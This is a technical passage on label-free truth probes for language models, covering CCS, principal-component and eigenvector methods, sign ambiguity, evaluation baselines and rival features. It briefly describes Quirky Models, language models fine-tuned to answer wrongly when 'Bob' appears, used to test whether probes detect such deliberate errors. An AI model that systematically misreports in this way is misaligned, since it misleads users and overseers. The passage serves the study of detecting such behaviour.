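Changing the signs of both θ and b replaces every probability p with 1 − p, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The consistency term becomes

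((1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²,

which equals the original term, because a number and its negative have the same square.

Reversing the probe changes the confidence term from min(p⁺, p⁻)² to min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². The smaller of 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 1 minus the larger of p⁺ and p⁻, so the two versions are equal only if p⁺ and p⁻ sum to one. For any other pair, the original loss changes when the probe is reversed.

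Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 0.9 and the "No" text 0.3. The consistency term is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04 and the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.13. The reversed probe outputs 0.1 and 0.7. Its consistency term is also 0.04, but its confidence term is 0.1² = 0.01, so the total is 0.05.

In general, reversing the probe lowers the loss on a pair by

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)(1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|),

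which is 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08 in this case. If the probabilities sum to less than one, the expression is negative and reversal raises the loss. Both factors are small for a probe that has met its objective. For the pair (0.96, 0.06), for example, the difference is only 0.02 · 0.10 = 0.002.

### The symmetrised confidence term

The original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) calculated the resulting loss for a probe that outputs the same number k for every text. The loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. At k = 0.6, which is just as far from 0.5, the loss is 0.4.

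Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, see no reason to want this downward bias. They replace the confidence term with

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)².

Reversing the probe swaps p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, so the minimum of these four numbers does not change. With this minimum as the confidence term, the sign symmetry is exact for every pair, whether or not p⁺ and p⁻ sum to one.

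| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Original confidence | Original total | Symmetrised confidence | Symmetrised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Reversed probe | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Farquhar and colleagues prove a stronger statement, in which the reversal may apply to only some questions. They use it to argue that features other than truth can also minimize the loss. A linear probe usually cannot reverse its answers to an arbitrary selection of questions, but it can always reverse all of them by negating θ and b.

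Under the symmetrised loss, the starting point alone determines the sign. If b starts at zero, a training run that begins at −θ is the mirror image of one that begins at θ, with the same loss at every step. Since the starting direction is random, both signs are equally likely. Keeping the lowest-loss run out of ten does not help identify the correct sign, because each run has a mirror image with the same loss.

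### Exchanging the members of each pair

The original loss has another symmetry that is always exact. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. A researcher could therefore swap the two texts in every pair, treating each "No" text as the "Yes" text and vice versa, and every probe would have the same loss as before.

This matters most when the centred activations of each pair are opposite vectors, φ̃⁻ = −φ̃⁺, as in the two-dimensional example. Changing the sign of θ while keeping b then gives the "Yes" text the probability

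σ(−θ·φ̃⁺ + b) = σ(θ·φ̃⁻ + b),

which is the old probability of the "No" text. Likewise, the "No" text receives the old probability of the "Yes" text. The two probabilities have changed places, so the original loss is the same, while every answer is reversed. For opposite activations, the original loss therefore has an exact sign symmetry after all. It differs from the earlier reversal because b keeps its sign.

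For example, let θ·φ̃⁺ = 1.5, θ·φ̃⁻ = −1.5 and b = −0.5. The probabilities are σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(−2) = 0.119, and the loss is about 0.037. Changing the sign of θ alone swaps the two probabilities and leaves the loss unchanged. Changing the signs of both θ and b gives 0.269 and 0.881 and raises the loss to about 0.095.

Real activations are not exact opposites, because both texts contain the same question and the activations share whatever the model computed about it. But only their components along θ affect the probe. Schouten and Bloem leave out b and show that the consistency term is zero exactly when θ·φ̃⁺ = −θ·φ̃⁻. The objective therefore pushes the probe towards directions along which the pairs are opposite, and for such a direction θ and −θ give the same loss.

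On new questions, trained probes can be far from this ideal. Roger found that the test loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss from always guessing 0.4. The probe often treated both answers to a question as true, or both as false. On those questions, the loss of such a probe may differ noticeably between the two signs, but the training data have already fixed the sign.

### Why the asymmetry says nothing about truth

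The original loss can differ between a probe and its reversal, but the difference doesn't show which one is right. A correctly oriented probe gives true statements the higher probabilities. If it assigns 0.7 to the true statement and 0.1 to the false one in a typical pair, the loss is 0.05, and reversing the probe raises it to 0.13. If it assigns 0.9 and 0.3 instead, reversal lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.05, even though it makes every answer wrong.

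The loss is lower for the correct sign when false statements lie further from the probe's threshold than true ones do, and lower for the wrong sign when the reverse holds. These distances depend on the shape of the two groups of activations and on b. Nothing about truth implies that false statements should lie further out. If someone showed that they generally do in language models, that could be used to choose the sign, but it would be a finding about language models and not a consequence of negation.

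Suppose all activations stay the same, but every correct answer becomes incorrect and every incorrect answer becomes correct. The contrast-consistent search loss of every probe is unchanged, because its formula does not use the correct answers. Training from the same starting point would therefore return the same probe, which would now be wrong on every question it had answered correctly before.

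The probe's confidence also cannot show which end of its scale means "true", because reversing the probe changes p̃ into 1 − p̃, which is equally far from 0.5. Fry and colleagues found that a more confident probe can also be less accurate. They compared two probes of UnifiedQA on BoolQ, a dataset of questions about short passages. The probe on the encoder, which reads the input, was far more confident than the probe on the decoder, which writes the answer, but it was right 52.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for the decoder probe.

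### Scoring a probe that has no sign

The loss doesn't determine which group of answers is "Yes", so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of the better labelling on each test set. In an appendix, they sketch a way to choose the sign from the logic of "and" and "or", but they did not use it for the reported accuracies. Fry and colleagues also chose the better labelling, which they describe as a supervised step that simplifies the evaluation.

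If a probe's true accuracy is a, this procedure reports the larger of a and 1 − a, so no probe can score below 50 percent.

Choosing the better of the two labellings raises the score even of a classifier that flips a coin for each question. On 400 balanced test questions, such a classifier gets 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the number of correct answers differs from 200 by about 8 on average. Whenever it gets fewer than 200 right, swapping the labels gives it more than 200, so its average score is about 208 out of 400, or 52 percent. With 100 questions the average would be about 54 percent, and with ten questions about 62 percent.

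Two points are too few to explain an average of 71.2 percent. When a probe is right on 71 percent of 400 questions, the better labelling is almost certainly the correct one, so using labels to choose it does not inflate the score. But the score then applies to a probe whose sign someone has already fixed. If the sign were random, the same probe would be right on 71 percent of questions half the time and 29 percent the other half, averaging 50 percent.

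Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on others, and probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that one direction separates correct from incorrect answers across different tasks. But the evaluation chooses the better labelling for each test set, so a probe whose "true" end changed from one dataset to the next would get the same score.

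Canavan and colleagues continue this practice by choosing the sign that gives the higher AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Reversing a probe turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, just as it does with accuracy. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) call this problem "sign ambiguity" in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for such probes. Their version of CCS avoids it with Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one fitted number and adds another. A negative multiplier reverses the sign. Platt scaling normally fits both numbers to labelled examples, which then determine the sign.

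### Random probes as a baseline

An untrained probe with a random direction is a fairer baseline than a coin-flipping classifier, which is too easy to beat because it ignores the activations. In the two-dimensional example, the difference φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻ is (0, 2) when "Yes" is correct and (0, −2) when "No" is correct. A probe with direction θ therefore classifies every question correctly if the second entry of θ is positive, and every question incorrectly if it is negative. When each probe is scored under the better of its two labellings, practically every random direction gets 100 percent.

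If the test labels weren't used to choose the sign, random probes would average exactly 50 percent accuracy, because θ and −θ are equally likely and each is right where the other is wrong. Their accuracy above 50 percent comes entirely from this choice, which in Roger's words can "extract one bit of information" from the labels. The choice adds 2 points for a coin-flipping classifier, but it can add far more when contrast pairs differ mainly along a few directions, because a random probe then tends to be mostly right or mostly wrong.

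Roger tested the random starting directions of CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J without training them, scoring them in the usual way. On some easy datasets, they averaged 75 percent accuracy. CCS and probes trained with labels both did better than lucky random directions would. He included only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 percent accuracy, so truth was unusually easy to find.

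In the comments on Roger's post, Burns agreed that random probes are a better baseline than 50 percent, but objected to calling the improvement modest, because going from 75 to 95 percent accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes do so well for most models and datasets.

Fry and colleagues ran experiments relevant to both points. They trained probes on five datasets with 400 test questions each and compared the probes with the average of ten random directions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the datasets.

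| Activations | Random probes | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 64 | 69 | 88 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 63 | 83 | 91 |
| DeBERTa | 73 | 77 | 91 |
| GPT-Neo | 56 | 55 | 76 |
| Average | 64 | 71 | 87 |

Random probes averaged 64 percent, below Roger's 75 but well above the 52 percent of a coin-flipping classifier. This suggests that training adds about 7 points to the average accuracy of CCS, whereas a comparison with 50 percent would suggest 21.

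The averages combine very different cases. With UnifiedQA's decoder on BoolQ, random probes scored 63 percent and CCS scored 98, so training found a direction much more informative than a typical random one. With DeBERTa on AG News, a dataset of news topics, random probes scored 65 percent and CCS scored 50, so training found a direction less informative than a typical random one, even though a probe trained with labels reached 94 percent.

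In eight of the 20 combinations of activations and datasets, the random average was higher than the CCS score. Some of these differences are only 2 or 3 points, which could be chance with 400 test questions. On three of the five datasets, CCS scored between 51.8 and 52.8 percent with UnifiedQA's encoder, about what a classifier that guesses at random gets once someone has chosen the better labelling.

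## The sign of probes computed as eigenvectors

Contrast-consistent search uses gradient descent from a random start, so two runs on the same data can return different probes. Some other label-free truth probes compute their best direction with a formula, so they return the same line every time. The formula does not determine which end of the line is "true", and this sign ambiguity is exact for any data.

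### The top principal component of the differences

Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method on the same centred contrast pairs. For each question, it takes the difference d = φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻ between the activations of the "Yes" text and the "No" text. If the two texts differ mainly in which of them is true, the differences should vary mostly along a truth direction. The method therefore finds the direction w along which the differences vary most, which is their top principal component, and answers each question by the sign of w·d.

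Centring gives the differences a mean of zero, so their variance along a direction w of length 1 is the average of (w·d)². This equals wᵀAw, where A is the covariance matrix of the differences. Negating w has no effect, because the two minus signs cancel:

(−w)ᵀA(−w) = wᵀAw.

The top principal component is the direction w with the largest variance. It satisfies Aw = λw, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance along w, so it is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. If w satisfies this equation, so does −w, with the same λ. This is true for any matrix A, whereas the original CCS loss has an exact sign symmetry only under certain conditions on the activations or probabilities. A numerical library returns either w or −w, depending on its algorithm.

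Each additional principal component has its own arbitrary sign. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 components into one probe. To keep them from cancelling each other out, they added the components one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. This aligns the components with each other, but the sign of the whole ensemble is still arbitrary.

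Averaged over the same five models and ten datasets, the top principal component reached 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS. Bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, reached 70.2 percent.

Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs. Once researchers have paired the texts and subtracted the group averages, three different objectives give nearly the same accuracy. In experiments by Fry and colleagues, even random directions averaged 64 percent when scored under the better labelling. But the objective sometimes matters. On T0, the model left out of the averages, the top principal component scored 65.3 percent, CCS 77.6 and bimodal salience search 79.0.

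The method also needs the correct answers to vary. If every claim in the training set were true, truth would contribute the same amount to every difference, and centring would remove it. Canavan and colleagues tested this on solutions to school mathematics problems. As expected, principal-component and CCS probes did much worse when all the training solutions were correct than when half were. But when all were incorrect, the probes did about as well as with balanced data or better. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as more plausible than others, which would leave some variation for the probe to find.

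### What the variance of the differences rewards

Nothing in the definition of a principal component mentions logical consistency. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, shows that the method rewards it anyway. Let s⁺ = w·φ̃⁺ and s⁻ = w·φ̃⁻ be the probe's scores for the two texts of a pair. Expanding the square gives

average of (s⁺ − s⁻)² = average of (s⁺)² + average of (s⁻)² − 2 · average of s⁺s⁻.

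The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, much like the confidence term in CCS. The last term is large when the scores have negative covariance, meaning that a high score for one text goes with a low score for the other. This term resembles the consistency term in CCS, since anyone confident in a claim should be equally confident that its negation is false.

Because the method adds these terms, a large variance can outweigh a covariance with the wrong sign. For example, activations might have two coordinates, one for truth and one for topic. The truth coordinate is 1 for the true text in each pair and −1 for the false one. The topic coordinate is 6 for the "Yes" text and 3 for the "No" text in half the questions, and −6 and −3 in the other half, with no relation to the correct answer.

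| Average over pairs | Truth coordinate | Topic coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² | 2 | 45 |
| −2s⁺s⁻ | 2 | −36 |
| (s⁺ − s⁻)², the sum of the rows above | 4 | 9 |
| (s⁺ + s⁻)² | 0 | 81 |

The differences vary more along the topic coordinate than along the truth coordinate, so the top principal component is the topic coordinate. A probe along this component classifies only half of the questions correctly, even though the truth coordinate is perfectly consistent.

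### VINC-S

EleutherAI turned the decomposition into a more general method, VINC-S, which it published in 2024. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The method chooses the w of length 1 that maximizes

wᵀ(αA_var + βA_inv + γA_cov + σA_sup)w,

where the analyst sets the four nonnegative weights α, β, γ and σ. The variance and covariance terms are the two parts of the decomposition above. The invariance term penalizes a probe for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same claim. The supervision term uses labelled examples where they exist. A sum of quadratic terms is itself quadratic, so the solution is again an eigenvector, and its sign is again arbitrary.

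It may seem odd that the sign stays open even when the objective includes labels. The supervision term rewards distance between the average activation of true statements, μ_T, and that of false statements, μ_F. It does so through their variance along w, which is proportional to

(w·(μ_T − μ_F))².

If μ_T − μ_F is (2, 0), the square of its dot product with w is 4 for both w = (1, 0) and w = (−1, 0). The labels show which average belongs to the true statements, but squaring discards that information. Without the square, the two directions would score 2 and −2, which would determine the sign. But the best direction would then no longer be a simple eigenvector, and the method would lose its main computational advantage. EleutherAI instead computes the eigenvector and then picks the sign with the higher AUROC on labelled examples.

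EleutherAI tested VINC-S on Quirky Models, a benchmark of language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" appears. The researchers trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's, where the model's answers are unreliable. With one style of paraphrase, the best settings reached an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers, where 0.5 is chance. The supervision term alone, which gives the difference between the two class averages, reached 0.63. Equal weights on variance and negative covariance, which correspond to the principal-component method, gave 0.611.

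The best settings all included the variance term and left out negative covariance, which hurt results when the researchers looked at all layers. This surprised them, because they had considered variance the unprincipled part of the objective. A lead of 0.018 is weak evidence for the method, since the best of many settings will lead partly by chance. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" and found no method that predictably generalized better. One reason to be cautious about the negative result is that the probes were trained on activations at the answer token, while the fine-tuning had concerned the last token of the prompt.

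### Relative contrast consistency

Schouten and Bloem draw a different conclusion about variance. Their ablation of the CCS loss suggested that the confidence term pulls probes towards high-variance directions. On film reviews, directions trained on that term alone had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, while directions trained on the consistency term alone had almost no overlap with the first few components.

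A probe can achieve consistency too easily, by using a direction along which the activations barely vary. All scores are then close to zero, so all probabilities are close to 0.5 and the two in each pair sum to about one. The confidence term steers the probe away from such directions, but also towards high variance when truth is not among the most prominent features. Schouten and Bloem argue for optimizing *relative* contrast consistency instead, meaning that the sum s⁺ + s⁻ should be small compared with the scores themselves.

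Schouten and Bloem use three matrices in two eigenvalue methods. The rows of C are the sums φ̃⁺ + φ̃⁻, the rows of D are the differences, and the rows of X are all the individual activations. Fry and colleagues had already built the midpoint-displacement loss from the same sums and differences.

Difference-relative contrast (DRC) subtracts one variance from the other. It looks for the w of length 1 with the lowest value of

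wᵀ(CᵀC − XᵀX)w.

The squared scores cancel, leaving the sum of 2s⁺s⁻ over all pairs, so DRC selects the direction with the most negative covariance. In the example, the average is −2 for the truth coordinate and 36 for the topic coordinate, so DRC selects the truth coordinate. Using D instead of C reverses the signs of the eigenvalues but gives the same eigenvectors.

Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) divides the variances and looks for the lowest value of

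wᵀCᵀCw / wᵀXᵀXw.

The ratio is 0/2 = 0 for the truth coordinate and 81/45 = 1.8 for the topic coordinate, so RRC also selects the truth coordinate. The numerator and denominator are both quadratic in w, so w and −w have the same ratio.

Statisticians face a similar choice when they look for patterns that are stronger in one dataset than in another. According to *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025), contrastive principal component analysis subtracts a multiple of one dataset's covariance matrix from the other's, and the analyst has to choose the multiple. A later version avoids this choice by comparing relative variances.

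### Results on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem tested the methods on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using either the token that gives the answer or the full stop after it. They ran CCS from 30 random starting points on each dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent at the full stop. Of its last three datasets, COPA tests common-sense reasoning about causes, and SNLI and RTE test whether one sentence follows from another.

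| Dataset | CCS, lowest to highest | CCS, median | Top principal component | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92–92 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Cities | 98–99 | 98 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 92–93 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| Translations | 99–99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Film reviews | 87–89 | 88 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 48–94 | 93 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| COPA | 47–52 | 47 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
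| SNLI | 81–93 | 85 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| RTE | 45–68 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

The top principal component is close to chance on the first three datasets, where both new methods score at least 93 percent. A later component captures the truth direction, which does not have the largest variance. The second component scores 97 percent on cities and 92 percent on Amazon reviews, and the fourth scores 94 percent on number comparisons. This is the same failure as in the two-coordinate example. One would expect it at the full stop, because that token is the same within each pair, while the answer token differs.

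At the answer token, the top principal component nearly matched the other methods on these three datasets, and the new methods were not always better. On SNLI, CCS had a median score of 86 percent, compared with 82 for DRC, 77 for the top principal component and 73 for RRC. The clearest advantage of the new methods over CCS is that they do not depend on a random starting point, which made CCS scores on SNLI range from 49 to 90 percent.

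Schouten and Bloem must have used some information other than test accuracy to fix the sign, probably the training labels. Burns and colleagues chose the better labelling on each test set, which keeps every accuracy at 50% or above, but several of Schouten and Bloem's accuracies are below 50%. Leaving the sign to chance would have made about half of the near-perfect CCS runs score near zero.

An eigenvalue method returns a list of directions, which can help explain a failure. If a dataset isolates one feature, the first DRC eigenvalue should stand out from the rest, as it does for Amazon reviews. For COPA, two stand out. After the sentence "The host served dinner to his guests", the choice in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2 on the first eigenvector, and the choice in which they were gracious scored −2.3. Other strongly scored examples followed the same pattern, so this direction seems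 to track unpleasant versus pleasant outcomes. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70 percent accuracy, slightly above the best CCS run. The eigenvalues show that there are two candidates, but finding out which one was truth required labels or reading the examples. The method also leaves the sign of each candidate undetermined.

These results are hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's. Without paraphrases, DRC is VINC-S with all the weight on negative covariance, the term that EleutherAI found harmful. Differences between the tests could explain this. Schouten and Bloem used one layer of one model and tested on the kind of statements they had trained on, while EleutherAI averaged over all layers and tested transfer to contexts where the model answers wrongly. High variance may be a poor indicator of truth at a full stop in one layer but still help to exclude uninformative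 directions elsewhere.

### Probes under linear maps

Burns and colleagues noticed a weakness of variance as a criterion. A network's designer could rescale a direction without changing the network's behaviour, as long as later layers undo the change. In the two-coordinate example, suppose we divide the topic coordinate of every activation by 3 and multiply the next layer's weights for that coordinate by 3. The topic coordinate is now 2 and 1 (or −2 and −1) within each pair, so its average squared difference falls from 9 to 1. The average squared difference of the truth coordinate is still 4, so that coordinate becomes the top principal component. The probe's accuracy rises from 50 to 100 percent, although the model's output hasn't changed.

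For the final embedding, these are exactly the changes that next-token predictions cannot rule out. In middle layers, most language models also normalize the overall size of an activation, so changing the weights may not be enough to undo a rescaling.

More generally, if every activation φ is replaced with Bφ, where B is an invertible matrix, the probe with weights (Bᵀ)⁻¹w gives the same scores as w gave before. Any objective that depends only on the scores therefore has the same value for both probes. Requiring the weights to have length 1 can break this correspondence, because (Bᵀ)⁻¹ may change the length of w by a factor that depends on its direction. The requirement has no effect on the correspondence if rescaling w leaves the objective unchanged.

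| Method | What it optimizes | Maps under which the best probe carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | Variance of differences, with w of length 1 | Rotations, reflections and a common scale |
| VINC-S | Sum of quadratic terms, with w of length 1 | Rotations, reflections and a common scale |
| DRC | Covariance within pairs, with w of length 1 | Rotations, reflections and a common scale |
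| RRC | Ratio of two variances | Every invertible linear map |
| Bimodal salience search | Ratio of variances within groups to total variance | Every invertible linear map |
| CCS, global optimum | Function of the scores and b | Every invertible linear map |

No map in the table helps with the sign. If w corresponds to w′ in the new coordinates, −w corresponds to −w′.

DRC did not select the topic coordinate at either scale, but it can fail when a second feature also has negative covariance. Let a sentiment coordinate be 0.5 for one text and −0.25 for the other, again unrelated to truth. The average of −2s⁺s⁻ is 0.25 for sentiment and 2 for truth, so DRC selects truth. Multiplying the sentiment coordinate by 4 raises the sentiment average to 4, so DRC selects sentiment instead. Rescaling can also change the gap between the first and second eigenvalues, which Schouten and Bloem use to judge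 a dataset. Only the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues are the same in all coordinates.

RRC is unaffected because the factor of 4 is squared in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio for sentiment stays at 0.2. For a general invertible map B, CᵀC becomes BCᵀCBᵀ and XᵀX becomes BXᵀXBᵀ, so if w solves CᵀCw = λXᵀXw, then (Bᵀ)⁻¹w solves the new equation with the same λ. The RRC eigenvalues are therefore invariant, which would make them a safer basis for comparing datasets or models.

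Linear maps also clarify a problem that Schouten and Bloem left open. They wanted to distinguish the weights that best classify statements from the displacement that would turn a true statement's activation into a false one's, but each of their methods returns one vector for both purposes. When a linear map B is applied to the activations, the weights change by (Bᵀ)⁻¹ and the displacement changes by B, so one vector cannot serve both purposes in all coordinates. The RRC solution w changes like the weights, and XᵀXw changes like the displacement. In the ideal case, where the members of each pair differ only along one direction, XᵀXw points along that direction.

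Bimodal salience search splits the differences into those with w·d below zero and those at or above it, adds the variances of w·d within the two groups, and divides by the total variance. Burns and colleagues chose a ratio so that the scale of w would not matter. Reversing w swaps the two groups and leaves the ratio unchanged, unless w·d is exactly zero for some differences. The objective therefore doesn't determine the sign of w either, although it is not of the form wᵀAw.

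For CCS, the result concerns only the lowest possible loss. A low-variance direction can reach the same loss as a high-variance one if its weights are larger. But Burns and colleagues start from weights of length 1 and train for a fixed number of steps, and the effects of both choices depend on the coordinates. They also divide each group of activations by its average length, and a linear map can change that length by different factors for the two groups. So two models with identical predictions may yield different CCS probes in practice. Bimodal salience search has the same problem because it also uses gradient descent from random directions.

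This dependence on coordinates may be useful. When activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually give those texts almost any scores. A probe can then split the training questions into any two non-empty groups and bring the CCS loss arbitrarily close to zero. Many directions also have an RRC ratio of exactly zero, so the objective alone is not enough to pick out one direction. Preferring short weights, and so directions with high variance, narrows the choice, but it helps to find truth only if the model represents truth on a large scale.

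## Other features that pass the negation test

Fixing the sign of a CCS probe would not guarantee that it measures truth. The objective rewards confident, opposite labels for a statement and its negation, and any yes-or-no property of the question can supply them.

### Counting the perfect solutions

Let h(q) be 1 if a question q has some property, such as an even number of words, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text the probability h(q) and the "No" text 1 − h(q). Its consistency term is (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0, and its confidence term is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction p̃ equals h, which in this example depends only on the number of words. Farquhar and colleagues prove this result for every h in their first theorem.

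There are 2ⁿ ways to assign "Yes" or "No" to n questions. Reversing the sign swaps every answer, so these assignments form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs. The table lists all four pairs for three questions whose correct answers are "Yes", "No" and "Yes".

| Answers of the probe | Answers of the reversed probe | Correct under the better sign |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, No, Yes | No, Yes, No | 3 of 3 |
| Yes, Yes, Yes | No, No, No | 2 of 3 |
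| Yes, Yes, No | No, No, Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, No, No | No, Yes, Yes | 2 of 3 |

All eight probes have a loss of zero. Someone who knows the sign can choose the column but not the row. A table for 20 questions would have 524,288 rows.

A probe with a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem starts from any probe. We can give the probe any desired answers g by reversing its outputs only on the questions where it disagrees with g, which leaves the symmetrised loss unchanged. The method fails only on questions where p̃ is exactly 0.5, because reversal doesn't change the answer there.

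Both theorems allow the probe to treat each question separately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that a linear probe can express these solutions or that training would find them.

### What a linear probe can express

Centring makes the differences d between the "Yes" and "No" activations sum to zero over the training set. The sign of θ·d gives the probe's answer, and the values of θ·d also sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive or all be negative. Centring therefore rules out the two constant assignments, "Yes" to everything and "No" to everything, for any θ.

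It may rule out nothing else. Suppose activations have more entries than training texts and are in general position, so that no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Centring makes the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations each add up to zero, but creates no other linear dependencies. We can then choose θ to produce any scores that add up to zero within each group.

We can get the answer "Yes" on k of the n questions, where 0 < k < n, by giving the "Yes" texts of those questions the score (n − k)c and the other "Yes" texts the score −kc. Each "No" text gets the negative of its partner's score, and b is zero. The scores in each group add up to zero, as required, and the loss approaches zero as c grows. With three questions, k = 1 and c = 3, the "Yes" texts score 6, −3 and −3, which gives probabilities of 0.998, 0.047 and 0.047 and an average loss of 0.0015. Doubling c reduces the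 loss to about 0.000004.

So 2ⁿ − 2 of the 2ⁿ assignments remain. Such conditions are common, because activations often have more entries than there are training texts. Burns and colleagues usually trained on 600 questions, or 1,200 texts, while an activation of Llama 2 13B has 5,120 entries.

Linearity is a much stronger restriction when there are more questions than dimensions. In two dimensions, each question's answer changes only twice as θ turns through a full circle, so 600 questions allow at most 1,200 different sets of answers out of 2⁶⁰⁰. Most of the allowed sets need not have a low loss.

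Most possible splits of a training set are useless on new questions. CCS probes averaged 71 percent accuracy on questions outside the training set, so training does not pick a split at random. The serious alternatives to truth are properties that the model represents strongly enough for training to find.

### Unbalanced labels

Centring excludes "Yes to everything" even when that is the correct answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains how this harms probes even when the imbalance is far from total.

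Suppose a truth coordinate is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and "Yes" is correct for a share r of the questions. The "Yes" texts then average 2r − 1. Centring subtracts this average, which puts a true "Yes" text at 2(1 − r) and a false one at −2r. The "No" text for the same question has the opposite value. The last column below assumes that the "Yes" score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and that the "No" score is always its opposite.

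| Share of questions with the answer "Yes" | Score of a true "Yes" text | Score of a false "Yes" text | Average squared difference within pairs | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 4 | 98% |
| 80% | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2.56 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 1.44 | 69% |
| 100% | 0 | (none) | 0 | 50% |

The probe in this table points exactly along the truth coordinate, but it still fails on many questions because the common answer lies so close to the threshold. Moving the threshold would correct most of these errors, since centring shifts all "Yes" texts by the same amount and doesn't change their order. But imbalance also shrinks the variance of the truth coordinate, which makes training more likely to find another feature, and moving the threshold can't fix that.

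Both problems seem to occur in practice. The post reports that accuracy and AUROC both fell considerably, starting at a ratio of 20 to 80 on film reviews and 10 to 90 on RTE. The fall in AUROC suggests that the direction itself got worse, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The post also reports that CCS was surprisingly robust on some datasets, which fits the results of Canavan and colleagues on wrong mathematics solutions.

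Imbalance matters most for rare events. Canavan and colleagues trained probes to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The imbalance could not affect a probe trained on labelled number comparisons, which reached 0.87 on the larger of two Llama models but only 0.67 on the smaller. Researchers could rebalance the training set using rough labels from a weak classifier, but Canavan and colleagues warn that this classifier might itself pick up the wrong feature.

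### Random words and the exclusive-or probe

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether probes learn rival features instead of truth in practice. They used three language models (Chinchilla 70B, T5-11B and an instruction-tuned T5) and trained 50 probes for each method from different starting points. They reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the one with the lowest loss.

In their first experiment, they randomly added "Banana" to the end of half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Both members of a contrast pair got the same word. On Chinchilla, label-free probes did well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50 percent with the added words. The top principal component and k-means, a standard clustering method, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed". CCS gave mixed results, and many runs identified the word with 100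 percent accuracy.

A probe that detects only "Banana" fails the test because it gives both members of a pair the same output, so its probabilities sum to 2 or 0 and the consistency term is 1. The successful probe has to detect a combination of the word and the answer. It gives a high probability to texts with "positive" and "Banana" or with "negative" and "Shed", and a low one to the other two combinations. This is an exclusive-or, up to its sign, because the output depends on whether the text contains exactly one of "positive" and "Banana".

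If we code "positive" and "Banana" as 1 and "negative" and "Shed" as −1, the combination is the product of the two numbers. Suppose the model represents truth, the word and this product in separate coordinates. A fourth coordinate, for the answer, disappears when we centre the data.

| Review | Added word | Text ending in "positive" | Text ending in "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
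| Positive | Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Negative | Banana | (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | (−2, 0, 2) |
| Positive | Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, −2) |
| Negative | Shed | (−1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | (−2, 0, −2) |

Centring leaves all three coordinates unchanged because each already averages zero in both groups. The word coordinate then cancels within each pair. The truth and product coordinates both have opposite values in the two members, so CCS can use either. A probe on the truth coordinate classifies reviews by their sentiment, and a probe on the product coordinate classifies them by the added word.

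Truth has the same structure as the rival feature. A text is true when its answer matches the review's sentiment, so truth is the product of the two. Any general rule that removed all such products would remove truth too.

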